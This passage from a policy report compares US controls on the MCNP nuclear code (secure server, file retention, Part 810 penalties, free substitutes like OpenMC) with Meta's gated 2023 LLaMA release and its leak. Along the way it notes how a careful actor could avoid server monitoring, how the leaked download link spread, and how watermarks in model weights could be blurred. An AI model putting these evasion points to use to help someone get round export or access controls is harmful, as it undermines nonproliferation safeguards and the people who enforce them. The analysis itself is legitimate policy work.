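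### The dispute over whether to offer it

FedScoop presented the case for the server to two outsiders. Edwin Lyman, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thought the server might be a mistake. Sara Pozzi, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, wanted her foreign students to get access faster.

Valentine argued that the server let more people use the codes, including some who would otherwise have been refused, while preventing diversion of the software. He also expected RSICC to learn from its users, who often run several codes on the same problem and compare the results with experiments. These comparisons can show developers where a code is weak or what it lacks.

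Lyman doubted there was enough real demand to justify the change in policy, and thought that the less available MCNP was, the better. He accepted that it was "not a complete nuclear weapon design tool", but said that some of its calculations, such as those for the core of an improvised nuclear device, could inform or support weapon design. He wanted the government to name applications in which access would make a dramatic difference to health and safety, and he did not think graduate students who "fiddle around with advanced reactor design" met that standard.

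Pozzi was not sure why anyone saw a risk, although she supposed that a code like MCNP could in principle help someone find the mass and shape of a critical assembly. She was concerned about her class on radiation shielding, where some of the foreign students had had trouble getting MCNP. She said it would be very helpful if they could get it quickly. Some had used Geant4, a free toolkit that often gave similar results but took much longer to run. She did not know whether any of her students had used the server.

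Valentine's reply to Lyman on weapons was weak. He said that the experimental and computational benchmarks RSICC collects apply to shielding, radiation detection and medical physics, not to making improvised devices. But Lyman was worried about the code, MCNP, which calculates k for any arrangement of material the user describes. Pozzi, who saw little danger, conceded this point more readily than Valentine did.

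He was more convincing about the need for MCNP. Other codes could do similar work, he said, but many had not been compared with experiments as thoroughly, and designers with less sophisticated codes have to allow larger safety margins. One project at the time came close to meeting Lyman's standard. Two Russians, in a collaboration with DOE, were using the server to study radiation doses to people who had lived near Chernobyl. The case is harder to make for a student's homework, unless training future safety engineers counts as a safety benefit. RSICC's sponsors evidently think it does, since students at US universities were among the first groups RSICC agreed to consider.

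The number of users gives Lyman some support. After about a year, a server built for 100 to 200 simultaneous users had about 50 active ones. But this counts only people who had applied and been approved, and far more may have wanted the code. Some students may never have heard of the server, and others may have given up or switched to Geant4.

Valentine's claim about diversion also needs qualifying, because under RSICC's own conditions most of these users would never have received a copy to pass on. As Lyman said, giving them access to the server adds some risk compared with refusing them. The server could still reduce diversion indirectly. For example, a Chinese student whose American office-mate has MCNP on a laptop may be tempted to borrow it, but is less likely to do so with a lawful account. The size of this effect depends on how often such borrowing happens, which Valentine did not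 say.

### What the retained files can reveal

Valentine's main safeguard against misuse was that RSICC copies and keeps every user's input and output files. It also monitors activity on the server and can track both approved users and intruders who try to log in. He thought it unlikely that anyone would do illicit work on a system where staff could easily review all of it.

RSICC can use the files to compare Li's calculations with Li's end-use statement. It can't do this for users with a licensed copy, such as Doyle. Once she has downloaded the code, RSICC has only her statement to go by. If Li had promised to study concrete casks and then modelled a sphere of plutonium, the input file would show the sphere's size, density and composition. Part of this comparison would be easy to automate. MCNP identifies materials by number (94239 is plutonium-239), so a program could flag any input with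 a material that did not fit the stated use.

Intent is harder to infer from what users run on the server. Students of criticality safety often model bare spheres of plutonium or uranium, because published experiments give them a known value of k to check their work against. A person with bad intentions could run the same exercise and produce the same file. Such a person could also learn MCNP on ordinary reactor problems and later use the skill off the server, leaving nothing suspicious behind. A cautious one would do the sensitive calculations elsewhere with a different code, so a clean record on the server is weak evidence of innocence.

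The value of the files also depends on whether anyone reads them. Valentine said that staff could review them but did not say whether they routinely do. Around November 2022, ORNL named six people who maintained and distributed RSICC's packages, and the person who manages the server also tests software and deals with developers. If 50 users each ran five jobs a day, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each input would need about 21 hours to review one day's jobs. At that volume, RSICC would have to rely on automatic checks or review only a sample.

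RSICC's licensing records have already helped investigators, and files from the server could too, even if no one had read them before the investigation began. The files show what a person calculated with a code, whereas a licensing record shows only what the person promised to do with it. None of Valentine's accounts of the server describes a case in which such files exposed misuse, so their value as a deterrent is unproven.

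### What it costs the users

Users know that RSICC keeps their files, but those who object have no other lawful way to run MCNP. A doctoral student's files may include an unpublished design or months of failed attempts, and a company's could contain trade secrets. Valentine did not tell FedScoop how long RSICC keeps the files or who may read them. He hopes to learn how people use the codes, which may lead to better software but suggests that RSICC has an interest in users' work beyond catching misuse.

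The burden also falls unequally, because RSICC screens by citizenship and never considers Americans for the server. If a Chinese student and an American student in the same class model the same cask, RSICC keeps all of the Chinese student's calculations and none of the American's. For the Chinese student, using the server is still much better than being refused.

Users can also have trouble logging in to the server. On 12 February 2025, Hargreaves (2025), in *Issues "Activating Token" on SCALE Server*, asked an online group of SCALE users to help a classmate on a criticality safety course who had to use SCALE from a server because he was not a US citizen. The classmate had a temporary password but could not activate his login token because the QR code would not appear, and several e-mails to the SCALE help address had not solved the problem. Five days later, a member of the group replied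 that he should contact RSICC directly if this was RSICC's cloud server.

On 21 March the student wrote that the IT department had fixed the problem and that they had logged in after 41 attempts. More than five weeks had passed, about a third of a university term. This is one student's experience, and nothing in the thread confirms that the server was RSICC's, although the description fits. An instructor with foreign students would be wise to start their applications early and have them test their logins before the course begins.

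## Evidence on leaks, enforcement and free substitutes

In June 2023 Valentine told a workshop on nuclear data that RSICC had distributed more than 150,000 packages "without issue", but he did not say what would count as an issue. He may have meant only that RSICC had sent each package to someone who was allowed to have it. He can't have meant that no customer ever came under suspicion, because he mentioned in the same talk that federal agencies had used RSICC's records in several investigations of its customers.

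### The Inspector General's review

According to the public summary of the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Control of Nuclear Reactor Safety Software Codes* (2021), federal investigators had found foreign entities that possessed, used or intended to use nuclear technologies developed in the United States. On several occasions, these entities had obtained the technology inappropriately or perhaps illegally.

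NNSA thought retransfer was a more likely explanation for this than an unauthorised transfer by DOE. In a retransfer, someone who received the technology lawfully passes it to someone who is not approved.

The Inspector General examined how selected DOE sites controlled the codes they shared. The sites' procedures were adequate and worked as intended, but they differed from site to site. DOE also had no coordinated way to oversee how people distributed and used the codes. DOE's management agreed with the Inspector General's recommendations.

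All of this is compatible with Valentine's claim, because a distributor's controls mostly apply before it sends out a code. Suppose RSICC approves an engineer in France, who later gives his copy of MCNP to a friend at a company that RSICC would have refused. The company now has the code, even though RSICC screened the engineer correctly and saw no problem when it sent the package.

Even rare retransfers could spread a code to many unapproved people. If users had passed on one in every thousand of the 28,000 copies of MCNP that RSICC sent out from 2010 to 2024, 28 unapproved people would have received the code, and each could have made more copies. RSICC would learn of a retransfer only if somebody reported it or investigators asked RSICC for records.

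Without coordination between sites, a person whom one site had refused might ask another for a similar code, and the second site might not know about the refusal.

DOE marked the full report "Official Use Only" and has not released it. The summary names no code, site or foreign entity, so it is not evidence that anyone leaked MCNP, or even that the Inspector General looked at RSICC. The title refers to reactor safety codes, which suggests programs like RELAP. The "technologies" that investigators found abroad may have included designs and documents as well as software. The summary also gives no dates or number of cases. If most of the leaks happened in the 1990s, they are weak evidence about the licence terms that RSICC introduced in 2015.

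Controlled knowledge can also leave a laboratory through publication. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) examined a hotline complaint that NNSA's laboratories had broken export rules by publishing research. It did not substantiate the complaint, but it covered only four publications. Los Alamos had published three of them under an exemption in the State Department's rules on military items, and the fourth, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was not identified as export controlled.

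NNSA officials still doubted that the exemption was the best way to approve research for release. The inspectors saw a risk that reviewers were clearing papers without the authority to interpret the State Department's rules. As in 2021, the inspectors worried more about who was responsible for the system than about any violation they had found.

### What licensing records can prove

If investigators find MCNP on a foreign company's computer, RSICC's files can quickly show whether RSICC ever licensed anyone at the company, and for which version and purpose. If it did not, the company probably got the program from another user or, if the version is old, from the NEA Data Bank.

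The files are less helpful for identifying who passed the code on. A recent version could have come from any of thousands of licensees, unless each download carries its own identifying mark. Investigators would need other evidence to narrow the list, such as e-mails or a former employee's move to the company.

Valentine did not give the outcome of any investigation that used the records, and he repeated the statement in his December 2024 slides without adding a case. Some of the records may have cleared the customers concerned. The investigations are therefore good evidence that the records are useful to the government, but they don't show how often licensees have broken their agreements.

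### Penalties under Part 810

RSICC's licence sets no penalty for breach, so the threat of punishment comes mainly from the Atomic Energy Act. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 810.15 Violations* (2024) lists the criminal penalties. Anyone who wilfully violates the section of the Act that Part 810 implements, or attempts or conspires to do so, faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. If the person intended to injure the United States or aid a foreign nation, the maximum is life imprisonment, a $20,000 fine, or both.

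Until 2023, the Department of Energy (DOE) could impose financial penalties only for wilful violations, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOE Issues Final Rule for Civil Penalties Under 10 CFR Part 810* (2023). A rule that took effect on 13 February that year extended the penalties to unintentional violations. Power companies and suppliers had asked DOE to exempt people who did not mean to break the rules. DOE answered that the statute did not allow this, and that a negligent violation could damage national security as much as a wilful one.

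The US Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024) sets the maximum civil penalty at $127,973 per violation. The maximum did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the calculation, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* by the White House budget director, Vought (2026).

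If a violation continues, each day counts separately. In one DOE example, someone who sends controlled information abroad in a single e-mail commits one violation, however long the recipient keeps it. In another, a company commits a continuing violation by letting an unauthorised foreign citizen see controlled information at its site on five successive days. At the present rate, the company could owe up to $639,865.

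The same reasoning would apply to Hannah Doyle, the doctoral student with a licensed copy of MCNP. If she e-mailed the program to a friend in Egypt, she would risk one civil penalty, and prosecution if she knew it was illegal. If she left it for five days in a shared folder that Li, her Chinese colleague, could open, DOE might count five violations. She probably wouldn't owe the maximum, because DOE considers a violator's culpability and ability to pay. DOE also treats people more leniently if they report themselves, and on its *e810 Reporting* page it asks them to do so within 30 days of discovering a possible violation.

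These penalties leave two gaps. First, DOE has only five years to bring a civil case, so after March 2028 it could not bring one over an e-mail sent in March 2023, and a leaked code can stay hidden for much longer than five years. Second, Part 810 does not apply if Doyle gives her copy to another US citizen in the United States. She would have broken her licence but not the regulation, and RSICC would have no record of the second user. If that person later sent the program abroad, investigators relying on RSICC's files would look at the wrong people.

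### The prosecution of Szuhsiung Ho

One criminal case under these rules involved reactor codes. In April 2016 a federal grand jury in Tennessee charged Szuhsiung (Allen) Ho, a naturalised American engineer, along with his consulting company and his client, China General Nuclear Power, the largest nuclear power company in China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016), Ho had recruited American experts without DOE's authorisation to help the client with small reactors, fuel assemblies, detectors for the reactor core, and the "verification and validation" of computer codes.

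The three codes to be validated were Chinese, so that last phrase does not mean that Ho had smuggled American software to China. PINE modelled the lattice of fuel rods, COCO calculated how neutrons behave in three dimensions, and MAPLE mapped the flow of neutrons in the core. An engineer from Colorado drew up a plan to validate them in 2013. He found problems with PINE and offered to stay another week or two. He returned to China in November 2014 to review the validation of COCO and PINE, and Ho's company later paid $22,698.54 for his services and travel.

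Another American sent advice on debugging two fuel-performance codes, JASMINE and COPERNIC. A Chinese employee thanked him for his lessons on preparing test data and finding bugs. The indictment mentions neither RSICC nor MCNP.

The client already had working programs but needed experienced people who could tell whether the answers were right. Ho had written in 2009, about a nuclear instruments project, that his Chinese customers wanted to "bypass the research stage" and go straight to final design and manufacturing. RSICC's licence could not have prevented the experts from helping, because they did not need to hand over a licensed file. Part 810 covered their work because it treats advice and training as assistance.

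Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiracy to violate the Atomic Energy Act. That August, a court sentenced him to 24 months in prison, a year of supervised release and a $20,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*. CNN (2017) described the charge and sentence as rare.

Prosecutors in the Ho case had years of e-mails, contracts, trips and payments as evidence. Someone who copies MCNP onto a memory stick for a friend leaves much less, so the case is a poor guide to how likely an ordinary retransfer is to be caught. It does show that the government will prosecute people for helping with civil reactors, even when it does not allege that anyone worked on weapons.

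### OpenMC and Geant4

People can also simulate neutrons without going through RSICC. OpenMC does much of what MCNP does for neutrons and photons, including calculating the multiplication factor, k. It can also calculate how a material's composition changes under irradiation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began writing OpenMC in 2011 and released it in 2012 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the source code.

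An international collaboration based at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, first released Geant4 in 1998, before OpenMC. Geant4's present licence also permits free use, modification and redistribution. It handles many more kinds of particle than OpenMC and is popular for designing detectors and medical equipment. But Geant4 is a toolkit, so users have to write their own program around it, whereas MCNP users only describe their problem in an input file. Sara Pozzi's students at Michigan often got similar results with Geant4, but only after much longer runs.

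Neither program needs DOE's permission, because Part 810 covers only technology that is not public, as Morgan Lewis noted. Li could download OpenMC in Michigan and take it home to China without applying under Part 810. The International Atomic Energy Agency encourages such software. Its ONCORE initiative links to more than 35 open-source nuclear tools, by the agency's count, and distributes two itself, both for the design or safety of high-temperature reactors.

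### How closely OpenMC agrees with MCNP

For ordinary reactor calculations, OpenMC agrees closely with MCNP. *Multiphysics Modeling of SNAP 10A/2 Space Reactor with Cardinal* (2025) used OpenMC to model 73 experimental arrangements of a small space reactor and reported good agreement with both MCNP5 and the experiments. The statistical error in k was below 0.000125 (12.5 pcm). RSICC restricts the use of its codes for space reactors unless the US government supports the work, but OpenMC has no such condition.

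*GURU* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that automates engineering work, partly by running OpenMC. Its developers tested OpenMC on HTR-10, a small reactor fueled by pebbles, and got a k of 1.01369, which is 59 pcm above the benchmark value of 1.01310. Storage casks like Doyle's typically have to keep k below 0.95, which is 5,000 pcm below the critical value of 1, so a 59 pcm error would rarely affect a safety decision.

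Other quantities are harder to calculate accurately. *Rossi-alpha Benchmark Validation of a Static Alpha Eigenvalue Capability in OpenMC* (2026) compares calculations of how fast the number of neutrons changes in well-known critical assemblies, which are experiments built to just sustain a chain reaction. OpenMC's results were within 3 per cent of MCNP5's for ten of the eleven assemblies with MCNP5 results. For the other, Thor, they differed by 5.8 per cent, but MCNP5's own uncertainty there was 5 per cent.

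Some of the smaller differences are more informative. For Godiva, an assembly of enriched uranium, the two codes differ by 2.8 per cent, nearly three times their combined statistical error. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may arise because the codes used different nuclear data. Several of these assemblies are uranium or plutonium metal, so modelling them is closer than modelling a power reactor to the calculations that worried Edwin Lyman, the critic of RSICC's secure server.

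OpenMC also does well on radiation detectors, with one exception. *Simulating scintillation detector responses with OpenMC and pyMPPost* (2026) compares it with MCNPX-PoliMi, a version of MCNPX that records each collision. For neutrons, the predicted signals mostly agreed within a few per cent. But for a californium source and a crystal detector, OpenMC's result was about 40 per cent higher across one narrow range of signal strengths, which could badly mislead a researcher who needed that range.

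OpenMC's newest features may not be in its public version. *Photonuclear Neutron Production in OpenMC* (2026) tests a feature, available only in an unofficial branch, that simulates the neutrons high-energy photons knock out of atoms. OpenMC's total neutron production agreed with MCNPX's to within 1 per cent when both used the same nuclear data. For light atoms, the two programs gave slightly different neutron directions. OpenMC corrects for the motion of the colliding particles and MCNPX does not, so the MCNP family of codes is not always more accurate.

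Agreement between two codes is weaker evidence than agreement with an experiment, because both codes could be using the same faulty nuclear data. But someone with good reason to trust MCNP can extend much of that trust to OpenMC when a published comparison shows that their results agree closely.

### What MCNP still adds

MCNP's main advantage is its record of validation, the comparison of its predictions with measurements. Los Alamos and thousands of users have tested it on many kinds of problems over decades. An OpenMC user can rely on published tests for a familiar reactor but may have to validate the code alone for an unusual one. The American engineers in the Ho case were paid to supply this kind of judgement.

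Regulators have a similar reason to prefer MCNP. A company that wants approval for a storage cask has to convince them that its calculations are accurate for that design. It could do this with OpenMC, but would probably have to provide more evidence. Reviewers at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also get MCNP from RSICC without a fee and rerun the company's model. Doyle could write her thesis with OpenMC and then find that her first employer needs someone who knows MCNP.

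The speed advantage depends on the problem. OpenMC is a serious competitor for reactor cores, where most particles contribute to the answer. Simulating thick shields requires methods that concentrate on the few particles that get through. Both codes have such methods, but MCNP's have been in use longer. RSICC also distributes ADVANTG, an Oak Ridge program that sets them up automatically, and Valentine reported growing demand for it.

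### Developers who wanted unrestricted codes

Restrictions on older programs helped motivate some of the free ones. Cyclus simulates the movement of nuclear material from mines through reactors to waste stores. Its developers complained in *Fundamental concepts in the Cyclus nuclear fuel cycle simulation framework* (2015) that commercial secrecy and security rules often confined such simulators to the institutions that built them, so other institutions had to repeat the work. They intended Cyclus to be open to all users and developers, "foreign and domestic".

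Arms-control researchers have another reason to want open codes, since people in rival countries must be able to check their results. Julien de Troullioud de Lanversin, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser wrote ONIX, a free program that calculates how materials change inside a reactor. Its documentation lists freedom from export control as an advantage for community research on reactors and arms control. ONIX can run with OpenMC, so a researcher can do the whole calculation with free software.

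One application is nuclear archaeology, which uses physical traces in an old reactor to work out how much plutonium it made. *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology* (2021) uses ONIX to simulate North Korea's 5-megawatt reactor from 1986 to 2020 and identifies which isotopes in its graphite would give inspectors the most precise estimate. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) combines ONIX with OpenMC to study how inspectors could recognise a very small nuclear test from the radiation it leaves behind.

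Openness to criticism can also affect the choice of code. *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024), a study of whether someone could misuse a fusion power plant to make weapons material, used OpenMC partly so that other fusion scientists could check or adapt the work. If it had used MCNP, a scientist in India might have been unable to repeat a calculation meant to inform international safeguards.

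Registration can also keep a code out of new AI tools. *FUSION* (2026) presents an AI research agent that can operate twenty nuclear-physics codes. Its developers included a code only if they could obtain the source without registering. CGMF, the fission program that Los Alamos made open source, qualified, but MCNP could not. As these tools improve, they may make the free codes easier for beginners to use, which would remove one practical obstacle to replacing MCNP.

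### What control of MCNP gains when OpenMC is public

A weapons programme with trained physicists could get most of what MCNP's executable offers from OpenMC and some months of testing. It would also get OpenMC's source code, whereas RSICC supplies only MCNP's executable by default. Restrictions on MCNP therefore can't prevent such a group from calculating k. The existence of a substitute doesn't necessarily reduce the burden of these restrictions on students and safety engineers, because many jobs and courses require MCNP itself.

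Refusals may reduce what the government can see. If RSICC turns Li away, Li can run OpenMC on a laptop, and nobody will keep the input files. If Li used the secure server instead, RSICC would have all of them. Lyman argued that giving someone server access is riskier than refusing them, but his argument is weaker when the person can do a similar calculation elsewhere without supervision.

However, months of testing can matter. A government that cannot risk a visible experiment needs confidence in its predictions, and MCNP's long record provides some of it in advance. A less capable group might never learn to recognise when a substitute goes wrong. Control also keeps MCNP's source code, with its many specialised features, from people who might adapt it for problems that OpenMC does not yet handle, and it gives the US government a basis for investigating people who pass the program on.

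The value of these benefits depends on the gap between the codes, which has kept shrinking in published comparisons. It now seems hard to justify delaying an ordinary student project for long over access to the executable, but there is still a stronger case for closely reviewing requests for the source code and newer specialised features. The same comparison applies to a restricted AI model when people can freely download another that is nearly as capable.

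DOE could make this judgement more reliable by publishing, without sensitive details, how many retransfers investigators have confirmed and which kinds of code they involved. It could also compare MCNP with the latest OpenMC on the calculations it most wants to control, and revisit the restrictions whenever the difference becomes small.

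## LLaMA in 2023, model weights released to approved researchers

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA in much the same way as RSICC releases MCNP. Researchers applied, Meta decided each case, and approved applicants downloaded a copy under a licence that limited its use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on a public message board.

### What Meta offered, and to whom

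Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, on 24 February. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Meta argued that limited access to large language models was holding back research into why they produce biased, toxic or false text. It offered LLaMA to academics, to people in government and civil society organisations, and to industrial research laboratories around the world.

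LLaMA's weights were valuable. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times its size, on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor. Training the largest version took 2,048 processors about 21 days, or roughly a million processor-hours.

Applicants filled in a form. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosts what appears to be a copy of the form's introduction, titled *LLaMA is a model reserved for research*. It says that Meta would review each applicant's "use case" and use their information only to assess eligibility. Meta's announcement named the eligible groups but did not explain how its staff would choose among applicants.

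### What the licence allowed

Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which users accepted with a click, permitted only non-commercial research. It barred military purposes, surveillance, biometric processing and work "in the service of nuclear technology". Under these terms, Hannah Doyle could not have used LLaMA to help write the input files for her storage cask. The licence also had an export clause much like RSICC's, which banned transfers to sanctioned countries and listed parties, as well as uses connected with weapons of mass destruction. Users also had to promise not to disguise their location.

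The terms on copying were looser than RSICC's, and confusing. The licence was personal, and the user could not transfer or sublicense it. But it also gave the user the right to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for non-commercial research, and required anyone who distributed copies to include the licence and a copyright notice. A researcher could have read this as permission to give the files to a colleague. The definition of the licensed software covered programs, algorithms and code but did not mention weights.

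An employer could accept Meta's licence for a whole organisation, but RSICC always licenses one named person. Meta's licence also had no rule on what users should do with the files once it ended. RSICC asks departing users whether they will destroy or return theirs.

### How the weights spread

Accounts of the leak differ by a day. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates it to a Thursday evening in India, which would be 2 March, when a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to the Friday. People downloading a torrent also pass pieces of the file to each other, so the owner has no central copy to remove. Someone then proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to save bandwidth.

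Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn (2023), told a journalist how the weights reached a wider audience. Presser began downloading the model by torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. It was apparently the link Meta had sent to the person who leaked the model. Presser used it to download LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have about 117 billion parameters, or some 235 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so downloading all of them at that speed would take about 18 minutes.

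Presser told other people about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a storage service that did not charge for downloads, and announced the new address in a post that drew more than 140,000 views. Meta could have made the link expire after one use or work only for the approved applicant. Either would have stopped others from downloading LLaMA from Meta's servers, but the torrent would have kept spreading.

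Anyone who received a copy avoided the cost of training the model. Presser put the cost of one such processor at $2 an hour, and at that rate the final training run for the largest model would have cost about $2 million.

Early users found the results poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code, changed them, and got much better text. The smallest model initially needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, Analytics India Magazine reported, but over the weekend researchers got LLaMA running on an ordinary gaming card. LLaMA's users got this kind of practical help free from strangers within days, while Szuhsiung Ho's client had paid American engineers for help with its reactor codes.

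### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta did not deny the leak. It acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It also began asking websites to remove copies.

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent on 20 March, asked GitHub to take down Presser's repository. GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories because Meta's agent believed that most of the copies infringed in the same way. The takedown made the weights harder to find through GitHub but did not affect the torrent. Meta also stated in the notice that nobody could distribute LLaMA without its express written permission, which is hard to reconcile with the right to distribute that its own licence granted.

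On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered hosted access or a restricted computing environment of its own, both of which are similar to RSICC's secure server. The senators thought Meta should have known that the model would spread, given how little protection it had.

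Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Experts told VentureBeat that the Senate letter threatened open-source AI.

### Meta's screening and RSICC's

| | RSICC, for MCNP | Meta, for LLaMA in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, institutional e-mail and postal address, and a PIN | Application form, reviewed before Meta sent a link |
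| Employer | Checked against denied-party lists; the licence ends when the user leaves | Had to be in an eligible group; the licence did not depend on the job |
| Citizenship | Applicant declares every citizenship; DOE reviews those outside Appendix A | No citizenship test, but a ban on users in sanctioned places |
| Purpose | Detailed end-use statement, which limits the licence | Review of the "use case"; any non-commercial research outside the barred fields |
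| Legal penalty | Prison or civil penalties if the transfer violates Part 810 | Loss of the licence, a copyright claim, and liability for Meta's losses |
| Record of recipients | Name, employer, version and purpose, plus yearly user lists from shared computers | Probably a list of applicants and their links |
| Means of tracing a copy | Request records, but no announced mark in each copy | A personal download link, which the user could delete |

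The entries on Meta's records and links rest partly on Presser, who inferred from the leaked link how the approval system worked.

The legal penalties differ most. Exporters can be imprisoned for wilful violations. They can also face up to five years in prison, or eight for some crimes, for a deliberate false statement under a separate federal law cited in the Code of Federal Regulations. By contrast, someone who lied to Meta risked a dispute with a private company in a California court.

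### Whether RSICC's rules would have prevented the leak

Better identity checks would probably have made little difference. The leak seems to have started with someone Meta had approved, and confirming a person's name and university address does not show that they will keep a file private. An end-use statement would have helped only if the applicant had revealed a plan to share the weights. A citizenship test has no clear connection to the leak, since nobody has established the leaker's nationality.

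Even good screening becomes less reliable as the number of recipients grows. If each of n people has an independent probability p of leaking the weights, the probability that at least one will do so is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. To keep the risk near 10 per cent with 1,000 recipients, Meta would have needed each recipient to be a tenth as likely to leak. One leak was enough because the first person to post the weights could supply everyone else.

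RSICC has sent out thousands of copies of MCNP, and its published record includes no comparable public leak. The threat of prison may be part of the reason. MCNP also interests far fewer people, and many of them hope to work in an industry where an export violation could end a career. Someone who wants to help a friend can also share MCNP privately instead of posting it on a message board.

The legal penalty is therefore the difference in the table most likely to have changed the leaker's mind. It would have worked only if the leaker expected to be caught, and a person who left a personal link in the torrent may not have thought about that. Hosted access would have been more dependable because approved researchers would have had no file to post. But they would have been less free to study and retrain the model, which was the main reason for giving them the weights.

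### What it would take to trace a copy

Meta had a better chance of tracing its leak than RSICC would have with an ordinary copy of MCNP. Presser expected Meta to compare the link in the torrent with its list of links. But the link was there only because the leaker forgot to remove it, and Meta took no visible action against the leaker in the first few days, Analytics India Magazine reported.

A more reliable method would put a different pattern of marks in each recipient's weights. The owner could make each mark by changing selected parameters too slightly to affect the model's answers, and record who received which pattern. Fourteen binary marks can distinguish 16,384 recipients. A model with billions of parameters has room to repeat each mark thousands of times, so that some survive if a user changes part of the file.

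The marks would have to survive ordinary changes as well as deliberate removal. Users often round the parameters to fit a model on a smaller computer, which would erase very small marks. Further training also alters the parameters. Two recipients could compare their copies and blur the marks where they differ. The owner would need to test the marks against all of these before relying on them, and keep the original weights for comparison.

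A match would identify the leaked copy but may not identify the person responsible. If a hacker had stolen the file from a university's cluster, the mark would lead to an innocent licensee. The owner would also need verified identities, secure records of each delivery, and logs of who had opened the file. Tracing happens after the harm, so it helps prevent leaks mainly if recipients know about it in advance.

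### From approved researchers to open downloads

After the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial as well as research use, rather than tightening its approval process. To download Llama 2 from Hugging Face, users had to share contact details with Meta and accept its terms. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, and the terms prohibited anyone from using Llama 2 to improve a competing language model.

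This kind of click-through gate is much weaker than RSICC's screening. It gives the developer a list of people who say they accepted the terms, but no reviewer has to approve their purpose. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* also lets users redistribute the model with the required notice, so someone can lawfully obtain it without filling in Meta's form.

Meta kept its request form, *Request Access to Llama Models*, which in June 2026 still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4. Some of Meta's restrictions depend on a person's location and employer, as RSICC's do. Under Meta's rules for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, a person who lives in the European Union but works directly for a company based elsewhere may use the models for that job but not for a private project.

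Institutions that the first licence would have excluded now use Llama. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was running versions of Llama 3.1 on its own networks by October 2025, according to its slides (LLNL, 2025).

Many American companies also use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, has said that the company uses Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba.

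### Arguments over gated release

The main argument for restricting access is that a developer cannot recall released weights. According to the U.S. Senate letter, a company can update a hosted model when people abuse it, whereas a released model stays available to criminals. CyberScoop quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that nobody fully knew what such models could do, so each wide release raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability in a model that was already widely available.

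Staged release is meant to reduce this risk. A small group tests the model first, and the developer widens access if the group finds nothing alarming. LLaMA's first stage lasted about a week, which was too short for most outside research. A developer can only keep the option of stopping after the first stage if the weights stay secure until testing ends, which is more likely with ten testers than with a thousand.

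Critics of restricting access to weights argue that it mostly restrains people who obey rules. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the example of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it consulted Meta, though anyone willing to break the rules could already get LLaMA. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called this the worst possible position, because LLaMA was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. The objection is strong when weights leak, as LLaMA's did, but has less force if access controls prevent leaks.

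The senators also accepted that openness has benefits, since outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine, and closed models may leave a few large companies in control. Presser guessed that the benefits would outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, partly because misusing a language model takes talent and time. Events in 2023 gave his view some support. Three months after the leak, the senators' examples of actual uses of LLaMA were automated Tinder conversations and Alpaca's false or troubling answers, while their warnings about fraud and malware were predictions. Presser's argument would be weaker for a model that makes skilled work much easier, so the mild consequences of LLaMA's leak are poor evidence for releasing a far more capable model.

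Substitutes matter more now than they did in 2023. If a company can download a Chinese model that does the same job, screening everyone who wants an equivalent American one prevents little misuse and gives customers a reason to choose the Chinese model. OpenMC limits the value of restricting MCNP in a similar way. Requiring RSICC-style approval for every model would therefore achieve little, but it could still be worthwhile for weights with dangerous abilities that no freely available model has.

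## Export rules for model weights in the United States and China

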